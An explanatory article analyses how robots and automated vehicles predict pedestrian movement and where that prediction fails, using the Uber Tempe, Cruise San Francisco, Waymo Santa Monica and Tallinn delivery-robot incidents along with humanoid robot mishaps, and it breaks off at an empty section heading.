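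Average errors also don't show how often a forecast misses by a lot, and large misses are the most likely to end in a collision. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) tested three networks that used only past positions. The best was off by 0.21 metres on average and 0.55 metres at the end of the forecast, but its final position was off by more than a metre in 7,521 cases. The next best had a final error of 0.70 metres and 11,572 such cases. The best network's final error was therefore about a fifth lower, but it had about a third fewer large misses. The third network was off by 26 metres on average, far worse than any sensible straight-line forecast.

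Better forecasts may not make a robot safer. According to *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2025), researchers have rarely tested learned forecasts inside complete navigation systems. Samavi and colleagues did so in 500 simulated trips through a corridor 1.75 metres wide with three people in it, changing the forecasts but keeping the same motion planner. The robot moved faster and more smoothly with learned forecasts, coming to a complete stop 0.20 times per second, compared with 0.73 with straight-line forecasts. But it was no safer, since the collision rates were almost equal, at 0.006 per second with learned forecasts and 0.005 with straight-line ones.

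### Margins with a guarantee

A robot can still use a forecast that is often half a metre out if it leaves enough room for the error. Conformal prediction calculates how much room to leave from the forecaster's past errors. Suppose a forecaster has made 99 predictions of where people would be in two seconds, and the ninetieth smallest error was 0.8 metres. If the next case comes from the same conditions as the first 99, there is at least a 90% chance that the person will end up within 0.8 metres of the predicted position. A major advantage of the method is that this holds however the errors are distributed. The guarantee does not apply when conditions differ, for example when the errors were measured among commuters and the robot is working near children outside a school.

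Guo and colleagues therefore adjust the margin while the robot is moving. Their rule, in simplified form, is

q_new = q + η(e − δ)

where q is the margin, δ is the share of misses the designer will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment. The value of e is 1 if the latest error was larger than the margin and 0 if it wasn't. With δ at 0.1 and η at 10 centimetres, a miss widens the margin by 9 centimetres and a success narrows it by 1. The two balance when one forecast in ten misses. A second term, left out here, keeps count of past misses and widens the margin sharply if too many pile up. The robot keeps a separate margin for each step into the future, since later positions are harder to predict.

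A safety filter then checks the proposed motion. At every step, the gap between the robot and each person's predicted position must be at least the required clearance plus the margin. If the motion fails, the filter checks alternatives such as holding still, slowing down, or braking while turning. If none passes, the robot brakes anyway and records that no action passed.

Guo and colleagues prove that the share of steps in which the robot comes too close to someone is at most

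δ + r + (the share of steps with an untracked person) + (the share of steps with no certified action)

Unusually, this guarantee comes with explicit limits. The margin does not protect a person whom the sensors miss. The bound also applies to a long-run average, so misses can still come at the worst moments.

The term r shrinks slowly as the robot takes more steps. If the tuning constant in the formula is 1, r is still about 0.23 after a thousand steps and 0.11 after a million. If a designer asked for a 10% miss rate, the proven limit after a thousand steps would then be 33%, even with perfect sensors. The actual rate may be much lower, but the proof doesn't show that.

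In simulation, the method performed well compared with three others. The robot crossed a ten-metre square containing 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians. At every density, it reached its goal in at least 80% of trials and collided in at most 10%. But each setting had only ten trials, so even zero collisions would be compatible with a true collision rate of about 26%. In a separate comparison with eight people moving in all directions, the same method collided in 20% of trials, compared with 10% in the main results for that kind of crowd.

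One of the competing methods also used conformal prediction, but its margins grew so wide that the robot made long detours. That robot took 102 seconds on average against a stream of eight people, compared with 39 for Guo and colleagues' robot, and never reached its goal within the time limit.

### The freezing robot problem

Roboticists call the extreme form of this the freezing robot problem. According to *Frozone* (2020), it occurs when the collision-avoidance software finds that every velocity available to the robot may lead to a collision. The robot then stops, or twitches back and forth, until the crowd clears.

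Even a little uncertainty about where a person will walk can leave a robot unable to find a safe path. For example, a person half a metre wide is walking towards a robot down the middle of a corridor four metres wide. If the person might drift sideways at up to half a metre per second, then in three seconds they could be up to 1.5 metres to either side. Their body could be anywhere in a strip 3.5 metres wide, which leaves 25 centimetres along each wall. A robot 70 centimetres wide that avoids the whole strip cannot get past, although in reality the two would pass easily.

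Better forecasts would narrow the strip, and many researchers have tried to solve the problem that way. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats an argument from earlier work that even perfect forecasts of each person would not be enough. Suppose people are walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, and the robot knows exactly where each of them would go if it weren't there. The forecast contains no gap, because without the robot they have no reason to make one. If the robot kept moving towards them, two of them would probably move apart. The forecast leaves out this reaction, so the robot waits for a gap that would open only if it moved.

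The remedy is to predict how people will respond to the robot. Samavi and colleagues build a rule for mutual avoidance into the motion planner. It assumes that each person takes the collision-free velocity closest to the one they want. The planner then works out the robot's path and the people's responses together. In a simulated corridor, a planner that treated straight-line forecasts as fixed, whatever the robot did, had 0.018 collisions per second. This was over three times the rate for a planner that combined straight-line forecasts with the avoidance rule. So the gain in safety came from modelling people's responses, and the quality of the forecasts hardly affected it. The test favoured their planner, though, because the simulated people followed the same avoidance rule, with randomly varied settings.

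Real people vary more in how they react to robots. The full title of *PeRoI* (2025), a set of recordings of pedestrians near robots, lists avoidance, neutrality and attraction, so some people evidently ignore a robot or walk up to it. Forecasts improved when the model included the robot's effect on people. *PeRoI* also notes that the ETH recordings, a standard source of training data, contain no robots. Guo and colleagues trained their forecaster partly on those recordings, so it had little chance to learn how people react to a robot.

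A robot that counts on people to give way can force them to swerve. Samavi and colleagues ran a 20-kilogram wheeled robot 240 times in a room with one to three volunteers. When the robot forecast that people would keep moving in a straight line, the volunteers swerved to get away from it, so it spent less time within 45 centimetres of anyone than it did with any other forecasting method. In one run, a man stepped off his direct route. The robot predicted that he would keep going that way and turned towards him, and he had to swerve further.

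More seriously, the planner in *SICNav-Diffusion* may choose a path that depends on a person stepping aside, because it searches possible futures for the collision-free one that best suits the robot's goal. A person who is looking at a phone, or who can't see the robot, may not step aside. Replanning ten times a second gives a small robot time to detect this and stop. Outdoors, the same robot covered 8.86 kilometres and drove itself 99% of the time, with a human operator in control for about a minute and a half in total. Relying on people to step aside is much more dangerous in a heavy vehicle at road speed.

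### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) names her as Elaine Herzberg, 49. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records the software's forecasts up to the impact.

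| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the SUV |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
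| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the SUV was over 100 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph, and the software tracked her until the impact. It failed to predict where she would go because of two features of the design.

To forecast a path, the software combined an object's previous positions with a typical goal for its class, but it discarded those positions whenever the classification changed. A woman pushing a bicycle is hard to classify, and each time the label switched, the software treated her as a new object with no known movement and forecast that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough, the software forecast that she would travel along her lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. The software never predicted that she would cross the road, although she was walking across it the whole time.

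Second, the software gave pedestrians a goal of crossing only if they were near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from her observed movement, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did. The simplest method, extending a straight line through her past positions, would probably have predicted the collision several seconds earlier.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the human operator took over sooner. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently.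 The operator received no warning when the delay began. When it ended, the software calculated that the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. The design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of an impact, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually with 0.2 seconds left. The SUV was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

The SUV was about 22 metres away when the software recognised the emergency. By a rough calculation, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph if braking had started at once but built up no faster than Uber's limit, because the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. After the crash Uber raised that limit to 20 metres per second cubed. With the new limit and the same maximum braking, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph by the same calculation. The one-second delay was therefore only part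 of the problem, because even without it the limit on sudden braking would have wasted most of that second.

Volvo's own emergency braking might have done better, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Volvo and Uber, the two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its braking system on, assuming perfect sensors. The SUV avoided her in 17, where it only had to slow enough for her to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

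The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. For most of the last six seconds, she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme. The contributing factors it listed include Uber's poor assessment of risk, and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber's software could not represent a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, even though Uber knew that people did this. Its training for operators included motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

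Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to allow for people crossing anywhere, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is good evidence that the changes fixed this failure, but Uber already knew the case in detail, so the test can't show how the software would handle another person who doesn't fit its categories.

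### A child behind a stopped car

At about 8.30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. The robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left and drove north at 17 mph past a queue of five cars facing the other way. The girl got out of the last car, went round its front and crossed quickly from behind a large SUV. The robotaxi braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports that fire department staff examined and released her. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After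 Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that this was the second case in federal records of a Waymo vehicle making contact with a child.

Unlike in Tempe, there were no positions to track until the girl came out from behind the SUV, so even a system that perfectly predicted the movements of visible people would not have predicted that she would appear.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the company's software detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked hard, from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Waymo also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The company doesn't show the calculation, but the claim is plausible. If car and driver both brake at 7 metres per second squared, a driver who starts braking just 0.3 seconds later than the car would hit her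 at 14 mph instead of 6, with more than five times the energy.

The comparison starts both drivers at 17 mph, but a careful person might have been driving more slowly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation five days after the collision. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines whether the car showed "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The regulator noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area. Before any sensor could detect the child, the software could have inferred from these that one might step out.

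The car was travelling well below the 25-mph limit where the collision happened, but that doesn't show its speed was safe. According to the NTSB, a 15-mph zone had ended only about 12 metres earlier, and a child is almost as likely to run out just past the end of that zone as inside it.

NHTSA is also looking at what the car did after the impact, which has concerned the public since a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the NTSB is separately investigating a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus in Texas. In early September 2026, the NTSB still listed the Santa Monica collision as under investigation and had not listed a probable cause.

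### Slowing down for people the sensors cannot detect

The following example is hypothetical, since nobody has published how far from the car the girl in the Santa Monica collision was when she became visible. In it, a child steps out 5 metres ahead of a car that takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At a speed of v metres per second, the car needs 0.3v + v²/14 metres to stop.

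| Speed when the child appears | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 2.8 m | Stops |
| 15 mph | 5.2 m | Hits at about 4 mph |
| 17 mph | 6.4 m | Hits at about 10 mph |
| 20 mph | 8.4 m | Hits at about 15 mph |
| 25 mph | 12.3 m | Hits at about 23 mph |

All five cars have the same sensors and brakes and detect the child at the same moment, so they differ only in how fast they were already going. A car can allow for an unseen child only by slowing down before the child appears. Slowing down helps a lot because a slower car travels less distance while it reacts and needs less distance to brake. At 25 mph, the car travels 3.4 of the 5 metres before the brakes take effect.

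The formula that limited a factory robot's speed at a given distance from a person also gives the highest speed at which the car could still stop, if the person's speed and the sensing error are set to zero. That speed is about 14.6 mph for a distance of 5 metres, and about 5 mph for a gap between parked cars only 1 metre ahead. A moving car is always about to reach the next gap, so a robotaxi that applied the rule strictly would crawl along every street with parked cars. This is another form of the freezing problem, in which the car slows for people who are probably not there.

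Designers therefore have to estimate the chance that someone will step out, and accept some risk where it is tiny. A rule about gaps would treat a row of parked cars at three in the morning much like a queue of parents outside a school, but the queue is far more likely to have a child behind it. A map and a clock are enough to tell the two apart. Driving at 10 mph instead of 17 for the hundred metres nearest the school would add about nine seconds to the journey.

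## Harm to third parties and harm after a first collision

A motion planner that forecasts where people will walk usually checks only whether a planned movement would bring the robot into contact with someone. That check misses people who get hurt when others try to avoid the robot. It also gives little guidance on what the robot should do after a collision, when its picture of the scene may be badly wrong. In Tallinn in October 2026, bus passengers fell when their driver braked for a delivery robot. In San Francisco in October 2023, a robotaxi hit a woman, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

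### The bus in Tallinn

At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot drove onto a pedestrian crossing at the junction of Luise and Tehnika streets in central Tallinn. Starship Technologies built the robot, which was operating for the delivery company Bolt. ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* gives the account of the city's bus operator, Tallinn Transport (TLT). TLT says the bus driver and other road users confirmed that the robot's signal was red. The driver braked sharply, and several standing passengers fell. The bus still hit the robot and pushed it along the road. TLT said up to nine people were injured.

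It isn't clear how badly they were hurt. According to ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*, the driver asked whether anyone needed an ambulance and nobody said yes. One passenger later complained to TLT about their health.

It was dark, and TLT board member Andrei Novikov said he didn't know whether the driver could tell at once if the object was a robot, an animal or a cyclist. If the driver had known it was a robot, he could have braked gently, even if that meant breaking it, but he may not have known, so he had to brake as if for a person. Novikov thought the driver was right to do so, and added that a more sudden stop would have been much worse for the passengers.

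### The red light and the standing passengers

Starship's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, blamed the robot's failure to interpret the traffic signals, El Cronista reports. He said darkness and a lit billboard behind the lights may have contributed to this failure. The pedestrian and vehicle signals also lined up from the robot's position, which made them harder to tell apart, and its light sensor did not work properly. No vehicles were approaching, which may have influenced the robot's decision to cross.

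Most of this describes a perception error, in which the robot mistook a red signal for a green one or failed to find the right signal. The faulty sensor may mean that some hardware failed too, although Aaviksoo told ERR News that the improvements would mainly be to software.

The remark about approaching vehicles is harder to interpret, because a bus was evidently close enough to hit the robot. Perhaps the robot did not detect the bus, or detected it but predicted that it would not cross the robot's path. Either would be a second failure, separate from misreading the signal. Checking for traffic should protect a robot that has misread a light, but it can't if the robot treats an apparently empty road as evidence that the light is green.

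Nothing in Starship's explanation suggests that the robot had any representation of people standing inside a bus. This gap probably did not cause the Tallinn accident, because a robot that had read the signal correctly, or had detected the bus and predicted its path, would have waited at the kerb. It matters when a robot detects a bus and correctly predicts that the driver can stop in time.

By a rough calculation, a bus passenger standing without a handhold starts to topple when the bus brakes at more than about 1.2 metres per second squared. This assumes that the passenger's centre of mass is 1 metre above the floor and 12 centimetres behind their toes. The limit is the acceleration due to gravity multiplied by the second distance divided by the first. Many passengers will stay up in harder braking by taking a step or grabbing a pole, but some will fall.

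Suppose a bus is travelling at 40 kilometres per hour and its driver takes one second to react. Braking hard, at 5 metres per second squared, the bus stops in about 23 metres. Braking gently, at 1.2 metres per second squared, it needs about 63 metres. If the bus is 30 metres away, a robot that checks only for a collision could set off and cross without being hit, but the hard braking could make standing passengers fall, so a robot that allowed for them would wait.

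Traffic law can hide the problem because it lets a robot rely on others to brake. In an earlier Tallinn accident, around 2017, a car hit a Starship robot that was crossing on green. In Delfi's *Kristiines põrkasid kokku pakirobot ja auto, seaduse järgi oli robotil eesõigus*, Starship's Allan Martinson says that the robot's sensor detected the car, but the robot carried on because it had right of way. This left the driver to prevent the collision. The robot was only scratched, and the car was undamaged. If the vehicle had been a bus, braking in time might have saved the robot but hurt the passengers.

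Another Tallinn robot failed to allow for a bus's movement on 22 April 2020. Rus.Postimees' *Невозможное возможно?* gives the driver's account. The robot was waiting on the pavement as he turned right. When about a third of the bus had gone round the corner, the robot set off and drove into its side. Nobody was hurt. The driver said the company's representative insisted this could not happen, until he watched the recording.

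### Whether the robot fled

TLT said that the robot left before the police arrived, and Novikov told reporters that it had "fled, if you can put it that way". Aaviksoo disputes this. He told ERR News that the robot contacted the company's support team, whose job was to move it off the road, then waited by the kerb, and that it stayed at the scene for about ten minutes. El Cronista instead reports that the robot contacted the team only after staying for about ten minutes.

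These accounts are partly compatible. A robot that drove from the carriageway to the kerb, waited ten minutes and left would look to a bus driver as if it had driven away. If it left before the police came, TLT's statement is also true. The robot's logs should show the order of events, and Starship has promised to share its findings with the public and the police.

Starship says it thought the matter was over because the bus had left and it detected no police or rescue vehicles. But the driver and TLT's control centre had decided to continue the route because damage to the bus was minimal, nobody had asked for an ambulance, and a stationary bus could have blocked rush-hour traffic. Starship could not tell from the bus's departure or the lack of police and rescue vehicles whether anyone had fallen.

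Estonian rules may not close this gap. Maria Pashkevich of the country's Transport Administration told ERR News that a robot's operator must make sure it stops after an accident and poses no further danger. The operator must also notify the emergency services if someone is injured and the operator can recognise this, for example through a camera. A robot's cameras may well record the bus but not a passenger on its floor.

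The passengers can claim compensation before anyone establishes fault. Lauri Potsepp of the Estonian Motor Insurance Bureau explained that the bus's motor insurer pays for injuries from sharp braking whoever caused the accident, and for damaged belongings such as a phone. If the insurers then find the robot or its operator responsible, the bus's insurer can seek repayment from the robot's owner. This is sensible for the passengers, but the robot's owner pays only if someone can identify the robot and show that it caused the braking. That would have been harder if the bus had stopped just short and the robot had carried on.

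By 2 November, according to *Робот Starship попал в аварию и «сбежал» с места ДТП* (2026), Starship was routing deliveries around the junction during its review and planned software updates.

### Eleven million deliveries

Aaviksoo called such accidents rare. According to his figures, reported in Rhein-Zeitung (2026), the robots have made 11 million autonomous deliveries and driven 24 million kilometres across seven countries, and have successfully crossed that junction over 4,000 times. If robots like these often hurt people by running into them, that much driving would probably have led to far more reports of it.

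The figures are weaker evidence about the kind of harm that occurred in Tallinn. If the driver had braked slightly earlier and just missed the robot, the same passengers might have fallen, and the robot could have recorded another successful crossing. A robot could also have recorded a success each time it crossed on red when nothing was coming. To measure harm to third parties, Starship would need to count how often its robots enter crossings on red and how often vehicles brake hard near them. The robots' sensors could supply some of this data.

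Even if every crossing carried the same risk, one collision in about 4,000 crossings at the junction is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from one in 700 to one in 160,000. The risk probably varied between crossings. If the billboard matters only after dark, the relevant crossings are those made in the dark with the billboard lit, and there may be far fewer than 4,000 of them.

Pashkevich said that the Transport Administration's system had registered no delivery-robot accidents with casualties, but that some may have gone unreported.

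### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran robotaxis in San Francisco. After one of them dragged a pedestrian, Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed a partly redacted copy of Exponent's report with California's utilities regulator.

At about 9.29 p.m. the robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman entered that crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked across the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan had. The Nissan's driver fled.

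The robotaxi correctly predicted that the pedestrian would be out of its lane by the time it arrived. But Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk. Slowing down would have given the car more time to respond to whatever happened next.

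The software also had the information to predict the Nissan's collision with the woman. Nearly two seconds before the impact, their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But the software compared each path only with the robotaxi's own, and according to Exponent it "did not consider the potential of a collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian". The robotaxi kept its speed for about a second after the Nissan hit her, then accelerated gently.

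Exponent calculates that the car would have avoided her completely if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed in the lane. It sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before the impact and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent also says that the collision may not have been avoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with its own figures, since the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before the car needed to start braking. Cruise went further in its public statement, saying that the car "unavoidably struck her".

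Exponent's analysis of human drivers is better supported. It assumes they take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake from that speed. Even the fastest driver would have needed 3.1 seconds but had only 2.9 from the moment the Nissan hit her. An automated car can react much faster than a human, but this car's software didn't treat a collision in the next lane as a reason to brake.

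### Driving on with a person underneath

The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman. It started moving again a twentieth of a second later and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph.

Cruise had programmed its cars to respond to a collision according to its severity, which the software estimated from the type of object and the part of the car that was hit. For this collision, a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. The software recorded a side impact, which led to a milder response called an outermost lane stop, in which the car moves to the edge of the road.

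The software judged the point of impact from where it had last tracked the object. Just before the collision, the car's body hid most of the woman from the lidar sensors, which could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The tracked position was therefore wrong, and the software placed her beside the car although the front bumper had hit her. Its failure to recognise her as a pedestrian made no difference at this stage, because it treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a vulnerable person.

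The outermost lane stop should still have kept the car in place, because the car was already in that lane. But the map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software made the car move. Exponent calls the wrong impact type the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. It found no hardware failure or software fault, so each part apparently worked as Cruise had built it.

The car received several further signs that something was wrong.

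| Seconds after impact | Evidence available to the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | Front left wheel runs over her and triggers the anti-lock brakes | Continues braking to a stop |
| 1.83 | Her feet and lower legs are in view of a side camera | Begins to pull over |
| 3.8 | Her body resists the car's motion and triggers traction control | Continues |
| 5.8 | One rear wheel's rotation no longer matches the others | Enters a degraded state and begins to stop |
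| 8.8 | | Stops, with her still underneath |

The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. The car eventually stopped because the mismatch between its wheels looked like a mechanical problem. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Exponent says that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without finding out what it was.

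A better forecast of the manoeuvre would not have helped by itself, because the software had lost track of the woman. A simulation of the pull-over would have shown the car moving a short way along a clear lane. Koopman argues that the software should have kept a record that a pedestrian had just been hit a few feet away and had then disappeared from tracking. That history was good evidence that she was still close by.

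### When pulling over is the dangerous choice

Cruise's engineers built the pull-over to reach a minimal risk condition, the state an automated vehicle is designed to reach when it cannot continue, such as stopped at the kerb. Despite the name, this need not be the state with the lowest available risk. Koopman notes that SAE J3016, the engineering document that defines the term, requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

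The minimal risk condition also depends on what has gone wrong. Under Cruise's rules for malfunctions, a car with moderately reduced performance would pull over. A car that had lost its main driving system entirely would stop quickly in its lane, because it could no longer be trusted to steer to a safer place.

Pulling over is a good default because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another collision or block an ambulance. When the trigger is something like a failed camera, there is almost never a person under the wheels. But after a collision with a pedestrian, someone is far more likely to be under the car, so pulling over can be badly wrong.

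A simple comparison shows how small that chance has to be before the car should stay put. Let H be the harm of driving over or dragging someone, b the benefit of clearing the lane, and p the probability that a person is under or against the car. Moving does more harm than good if

pH > (1 − p)b

If H is a thousand times b, the car should stay where it is whenever p is above about one in a thousand. Nobody can put exact numbers on H and b, but once the car has hit something the size of a person and lost track of it, p is surely well above one in a thousand. Even if the collision had been a side impact, she might have been lying next to a wheel.

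Once the software had classified the impact as "side", Cruise's design ignored this uncertainty. Waiting for remote staff could have reduced it. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already dragging her. Koopman recommends that after any detected collision, a car wait briefly for remote staff and stay still until the position of everyone nearby is clear, including anyone who might be underneath. He suspects that criticism of stalled robotaxis blocking San Francisco's streets had pushed designers away from waiting. A strict version of his rule would leave some cars blocking traffic after trivial bumps, but that seems better than risking driving over someone.

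The accident was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. Those miles are some evidence of how often its cars hit people, but almost none of how they behave after hitting someone, because that had hardly ever happened. Developers have to use dummies or simulation to test what a car does after a collision, because ordinary driving doesn't produce enough cases.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, accusing the company of not disclosing the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and says it updated the software to address the underlying problems. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports Cruise commissioned are as favourable to the company as possible, but they still contain enough detail to show that the Nissan driver was not the only cause of the dragging.

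### Rail tracks, bus shelters and ambulances

About 5,000 delivery robots work in the United States, mostly without incident, according to an analyst quoted in The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026). The article also mentions robots that blocked ambulances, collided with trains and drove through glass, but it gives no causes, so any diagnosis of these cases is tentative.

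In March 2026, delivery robots collided with bus shelters in Chicago. If they hit the glass panels, the most likely cause is that they failed to detect the glass, because cameras and lidar often register what is behind clear glass instead. Brake or steering faults are possible, but it would be a coincidence if independent faults led to collisions with the same kind of obstacle. Broken glass could cut someone waiting inside a shelter even if the robot never touched them.

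A robot can block an ambulance even when its sensors and motors work. If it stops whenever something large approaches, it will stop for an ambulance too, and on a narrow ramp or crossing, this supposedly safe response blocks the way. The robot fails to predict what the ambulance crew will need to do next. Even if it can predict that, it will stay put if its objective gives no weight to other people's delays.

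On 15 January 2026 a delivery robot stopped on a rail line in Miami. A dead motor, a lost connection or a rule to halt for obstacles could each have caused this, so we can't tell from the stop alone whether hardware, perception or prediction failed. Stopping is safe almost everywhere on a pavement but very dangerous on a track. Before a robot enters a track, it should therefore check that there is room on the far side and that it has enough charge to get there. If its motor dies between the rails, it has no safe action left, and the remaining protection is for someone to warn the railway in time.

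## Humanoid robots: falls and scripted movements

A two-legged robot falls over when it loses power, so the kind of emergency stop that makes a factory arm safe can bring a humanoid down on the person it was meant to protect. Humanoids also hurt people with movements that work exactly as planned. Most of these are prerecorded kicks and dance steps, which the robot repeats even if a child is within reach.

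The evidence on humanoids is much weaker than the evidence on the robotaxi crashes. It consists mostly of short videos and press reports, and people were operating some of the robots by remote control.

### Why standing takes power

An object can stand still without toppling as long as its centre of mass is above its support polygon, the area inside a string stretched round all its points of contact with the ground. *Locomotion Beyond Feet* (2026) points out that a robot on legs has a small polygon, which shrinks to a single foot during each step. On difficult ground, this small polygon often forces the robot to move abruptly. Even when standing still, a humanoid usually needs its motors to stop its knees and ankles from folding.

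A balance controller measures how far the body is leaning and how fast the lean is changing, typically hundreds of times a second. It then chooses a target angle for each joint, so that the feet push against the ground and bring the body upright. In a common design, each motor's torque is

τ = K_p(q_target − q) − K_d·q̇

where q is the joint's present angle, q̇ is the speed at which it is turning, and K_p and K_d are constants. The further the joint is from its target, the harder the motor pushes.

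This works only if pushing with the feet moves the body in the way the controller was designed for. If the robot is hanging from a hook, its legs push against air and the lean remains. The controller may then command larger corrections, which make the limbs swing. The swinging rocks the body, the controller reacts to that too, and the resulting movements can look like an attack to a bystander.

### Two robots hanging from cranes

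A video that spread in May 2025 shows a Unitree H1 humanoid robot thrashing its arms and legs while hanging from a frame near two engineers in an unidentified factory. The robot is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 47 kilograms. heise online's *Malfunction* reports that one of the engineers repositioned the suspension and switched the robot off, and that nobody was hurt.

The usual explanation is that the robot was tethered by its head, and its controller treated the pull of the tether as a fall. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* traces this explanation to a YouTube channel and says Unitree had not confirmed it. Knutsson, in *Humanoid robot malfunctions, sparks viral panic*, presents it as the conclusion of unnamed "investigators". He may well have relied on the same material. New Atlas gives the robot's joint torque as both 360 newton-metres and 365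 pound-feet, which can't both be right, and Knutsson repeats the pound-feet figure.

The tether explanation is still plausible, partly because of a similar case two months later. Another H1 thrashed while hanging from a crane until the whole apparatus crashed down, narrowly missing the people nearby. *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025) quotes the robot's owner, Cix Liv of the robot-fighting company REK, as saying "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground." Liv's explanation is first-hand, but nobody independent has verified the clip, and Liv had asked people to make it go viral to pay for repairs.

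If these explanations are right, it was mainly the operators who failed to foresee what would happen. The controllers had no representation of a hook or a missing floor, so they could not predict what their corrections would do, but the operators could see both. The designers could also have added a simple check that both feet are bearing weight before the balance controller starts.

### How a robot replays a dance

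Robotics 24/7's *Unitree Robotics teaches humanoids to dance with motion capture data* (2025) reports that Unitree trained three of its humanoids to dance from recordings of human movement. This method typically has four steps.

1. They record a performer's movements with motion capture.
2. They convert the recording to the robot's proportions and joints.
3. They train a controller in simulation, rewarding it for staying close to the recording without falling.
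4. At the show, an operator starts the routine, and the controller follows the recording while correcting the robot's balance.

Such a controller needs only the recording, the robot's joint angles and the tilt of its body. It receives no information about the audience, even if the robot has cameras for other purposes. It would detect a child only as resistance, after a limb had hit the child. The torque formula would then make the motor push harder, because the child was keeping the limb from its target.

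Someone else therefore has to predict where the limbs will go. This is much easier than predicting how a crowd will move, because the recording fixes nearly everything in advance. Suppose a robot 1.3 metres tall takes two steps of 0.3 metres and then kicks with a leg 0.7 metres long. Its foot can reach 1.3 metres from where it started. If it falls forward after the second step, its head lands about 1.9 metres from the start. Keeping spectators 2.5 metres from the start would leave some room for the robot to drift and for a child to lean in.

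### The injury in Xiangyang

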